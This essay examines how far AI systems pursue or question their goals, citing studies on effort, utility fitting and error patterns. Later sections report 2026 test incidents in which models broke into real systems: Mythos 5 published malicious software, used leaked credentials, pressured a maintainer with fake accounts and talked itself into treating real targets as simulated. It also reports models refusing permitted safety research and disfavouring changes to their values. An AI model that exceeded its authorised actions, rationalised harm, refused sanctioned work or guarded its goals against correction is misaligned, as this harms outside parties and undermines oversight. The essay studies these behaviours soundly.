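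One answer is that a paperclip maximiser can pursue intelligence as a means and leave the paperclips until later. The author grants this, but doubts that its motives would survive so much change. It also matters how much slower the paperclip maximiser grows. Suppose its resources grow by 9.9 per cent a year and a rival's by 10 per cent. After a thousand years the rival's resources will have grown about 2.5 times as much, which the paperclip maximiser could have offset with a head start of less than ten years. If a small lead is enough to take control of everything, selection may not have time to work.

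The author calls this kind of takeover "the real crux", and replies that a ruler with no rivals would still need great intelligence to repair itself, police its successors and anticipate threats. But such a ruler could need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. A commenter questioned whether competition favours intelligence, since ants do extremely well without much of it, and a world of programs that need few resources and copy quickly might favour swarms of simple ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with us for control, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

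Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept the argument, because showing that a goal is unlikely doesn't show that it is impossible. The post is more useful as a challenge to predictions about AI, though even there a lot depends on what does the selecting. Heylighen expects people to keep the AIs most useful to them, which would make AI submissive, whereas *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* describes a contest between AIs that people may no longer control.

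The author lists several observations that would count against the post's argument. Increasingly capable models might keep their literal training targets even when their concepts change greatly, or self-modifying systems might protect whatever goals they inherited. Agents with rigid, narrow goals might regularly beat agents that seek intelligence in complex environments. Researchers can look for all of these in present systems. A takeover by an AI with a simple goal would also be evidence against the argument, but it would come too late to use.

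## How far language models pursue and question the goals they are given

An expected utility maximiser would use all its abilities to reach its goal and would never question whether the goal was worth reaching. When a user gives a language model a goal, the model might differ in both ways. It can attempt the task without using all its abilities, and it can also object to the task.

### Effort and ability

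A model that builds a poor tower out of blocks may be bad at building, or it may not be trying very hard. Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't separate the two, since a clumsy mouse gets a low score however much it wants the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what a model achieved with what its own skills would have allowed:

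GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average score on the task, R_random is the average score from acting at random, and R_full is an estimate of what the model would score if it used its skills fully. A model that uses its skills fully gets 1, even if those skills are poor, and a model that does no better than chance gets 0.

Everitt and colleagues estimated R_full by breaking each task into subtasks and testing the model on those separately. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It doesn't know their heights, which range from 5 to 10 cm, but it can measure any block as often as it likes. The measurements have a typical error of 10 per cent, so for an 8 cm block, averaging 16 of them cuts the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm. In the matching subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block.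 The researchers added the errors from this subtask to the true heights in the tower task and calculated which two blocks the model would have chosen.

Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 cm high. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15.3 cm on average. If the model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15.3) / (16.8 − 15.3) = 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6.

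A second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of these.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its skills allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks,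 which suggests that the formula measures a fairly stable property.

The method assesses only effort towards the goal in the prompt. Developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops taking measurements early may be balancing the user's goal against those aims. The method also assumes that a small task takes less motivation than a large one, which seems reasonable but needn't always be true.

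These models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also tried some models that reason at length before answering, but couldn't test them systematically because the models often made up the environment's responses. We therefore can't learn much from the scores about the models people use today, some of which have worked on a single task for more than a day.

### A key without a door

The corridor robot valued a key only when a locked door stood between it and its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried something similar with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time.

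When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but collected the useless key in 17 per cent. Three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. There the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key.

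The model had no reason to pick up the key in case it proved useful, because it could see the whole map and there was no door on it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't fully suppress this association. Otherwise its behaviour followed the goal quite closely. Rotating or reflecting the map made no significant difference, so it wasn't just inclined to move in certain directions.

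The model made more mistakes on larger grids. It chose the best available move 97 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79 per cent of the time on 15 by 15 grids. It might have pursued the goal less consistently on the larger grids, or represented them less accurately. To find out, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers used to read information from a network's internal activity. The better type of probe correctly identified about 70 per cent of the squares. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but often missed walls.

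The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map the probe had recovered. On average, 58 per cent of the model's mistakes would have been correct moves on that map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some of the matches must be luck, since one or two of the four directions are usually best on any map. The recovered map also fitted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real one did.

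It also isn't clear that the model uses the information the probes detected to choose its moves. Its moves didn't change when the researchers altered its internal activity in one layer at a time, only when they altered every layer at once.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

A simpler way to find out what a model prefers is to ask it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They put each question several times, with the options in both orders, and then fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency:

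P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is the variance of that utility across answers, and Φ uses the normal distribution to turn the result into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

A utility function predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the dean's office, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose by tossing a coin. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

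Shah's construction can fit a utility function to any behaviour after the event, but the function Mazeika and colleagues fitted also had to predict choices they had left out of the fitting, which makes their result informative. It is much weaker evidence of completeness, because the models had to answer "A" or "B" and couldn't report a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues took decisiveness as a sign that preferences were becoming complete. A better test would be to improve one option slightly, as with the dollar added to the Fabergé egg, and see whether the models then favoured it.

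These were also mostly stated preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but according to Mazeika and colleagues it may deny any such preference if asked directly. The experiment doesn't show which answer would guide the model's actions.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Consistent answers to short questions don't guarantee consistent behaviour on long tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at whether models fail in the same way each time, as they would if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They used a standard formula from statistics:

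error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, so it scores 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance and it scores 1. For multiple-choice questions, they used a similar formula for probabilities.

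Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more inconsistent their errors became. Hard questions take longer, which might have explained this, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more inconsistent. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time.

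Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers think the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently, and expect the failures of advanced AI on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

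Inconsistent results don't imply inconsistent goals, however. A chess player can lose in a different way every time and still want to win every game. The share of error due to variance can also rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 4, total error drops from 18 to 5, but the share due to variance rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clear and correct objectives. They would expect consistent errors to dominate as a model became more capable if developers trained it to pursue the wrong objective.

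### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several models pursued their assigned tasks far too persistently. Developers often test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks by asking it to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during such tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

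In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. It planned to publish malicious software in a public repository so that the target would install it. To publish there, it needed an account, which required an email address. It thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. It eventually found a free email provider and published the software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

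Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the test. The models pursued the objective in the prompt by means that nobody had authorised. Müller and Cannon's imaginary go machine reasons in much the same way when it considers robbing a bank to bribe its opponent.

In the reasoning it wrote before acting, Mythos 5 usually called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later withdrew that judgement. When Anthropic showed the evidence from the run piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged that it was dealing with real systems in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

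The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar incident in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the test conditions were deliberately permissive, with internet access on and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

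### Calling an attack harmful and continuing it

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the UK incident with simulated tools. In a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted into this summary as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Then they either let Mythos 5 carry on or asked it about the maintainer.

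With about four additions, the model more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack every time the researchers let it carry on with the task. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. By Hägele and colleagues' standard, Mythos 5's error in this replay was systematic, although the task was long and difficult.

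Anthropic ran similar experiments on its own incident. At one point in the run, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 11 per cent of cases, rising to about 88 per cent when the evidence for this was stronger. It acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of cases either way. Adding a line that said outright that the machine it had reached was on the public internet stopped the original attack every time, though in 22 per cent of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

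This seems to conflict with the UK result, where plain statements about the maintainer made no difference. The difference may be partly due to where the information appeared. Anthropic found that a reminder of the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of runs if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent if three turns of the model's own work came after it. The UK researchers put their statements in a summary of earlier work, where the model may have given them less weight.

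When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic's researchers also asked why it was going ahead. In 56 per cent of these cases, the model changed its stated belief to suit the plan, withdrawing the admission and claiming to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they call their evidence for this indirect, and they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

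The smoker who concludes that she should quit and then lights another cigarette is in a similar position. The results fit Häggström's claim that a machine can understand a moral objection and carry on regardless, but they may also have a less philosophical explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training a model to answer direct questions responsibly may not carry over to how it behaves during long tasks. If so, a good answer about ethics is poor evidence that a model will apply the same standard during a long task.

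### Models that decline or object

Some models did stop. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight of them through 100 simulated security tests, each with an opportunity to attack people outside the test. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it didn't, the main explanation it gave in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
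|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model assessed what it was doing. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to. The low rates for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because these models much more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Results also depend heavily on the scenario. In a different simulated test by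 Anthropic, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain because the model stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated.

A model that declines an attack because it is "out of scope" is rejecting a means that falls outside its assignment, and may have no view on whether the hidden data is worth finding. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved similarly in one of Anthropic's incidents, where it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

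An internal Anthropic research model was carrying out an attack while convinced that it was working in a replica of the whole internet. When it realised its mistake, it stopped at once without being told to. But when Anthropic reran parts of the incident, the model usually continued the attack, so the incident is only weak evidence that the model reconsiders a task in light of its effects on other people.

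In tests where models acted as coding assistants inside an AI company, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, citing concerns about the direction of the research and about being involved in their own training. This is closer to questioning whether a goal is worth pursuing than anything in the security tests. UK AISI found that later models refused substantially less often, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test.

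Such a change between versions suggests that refusing depends heavily on training. Refusing could still involve reflection, since people's willingness to object also depends on their upbringing. A more revealing test is whether an objection responds to the reasons the model gives for it. If a model objects to a research project's direction, it should drop the objection when the direction changes and raise it again in an unfamiliar project with the same fault. It should also act on the objection during a task, not only when asked for its opinion, which Mythos 5 mostly failed to do.

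A model could pass all these tests and still be judging the user's goal by fixed values it learned in training. A paperclip maximiser would also refuse to make thumbtacks, because they don't serve its fixed goal. To show that a model reflects on its ends, we would have to test whether it can question the values behind its refusals. Mazeika and colleagues came close to this when they asked models to rank futures in which some of their preferences had reversed. Larger models disfavoured such futures more, especially those that reversed their strongest preferences. We would expect this pattern if models tried to preserve their goals, but the models were answering forced choices, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that the results don't show models actively resisting a change to their values. The answers may also be a poor guide to how the models would act, as Mythos 5's answers about harm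 were.
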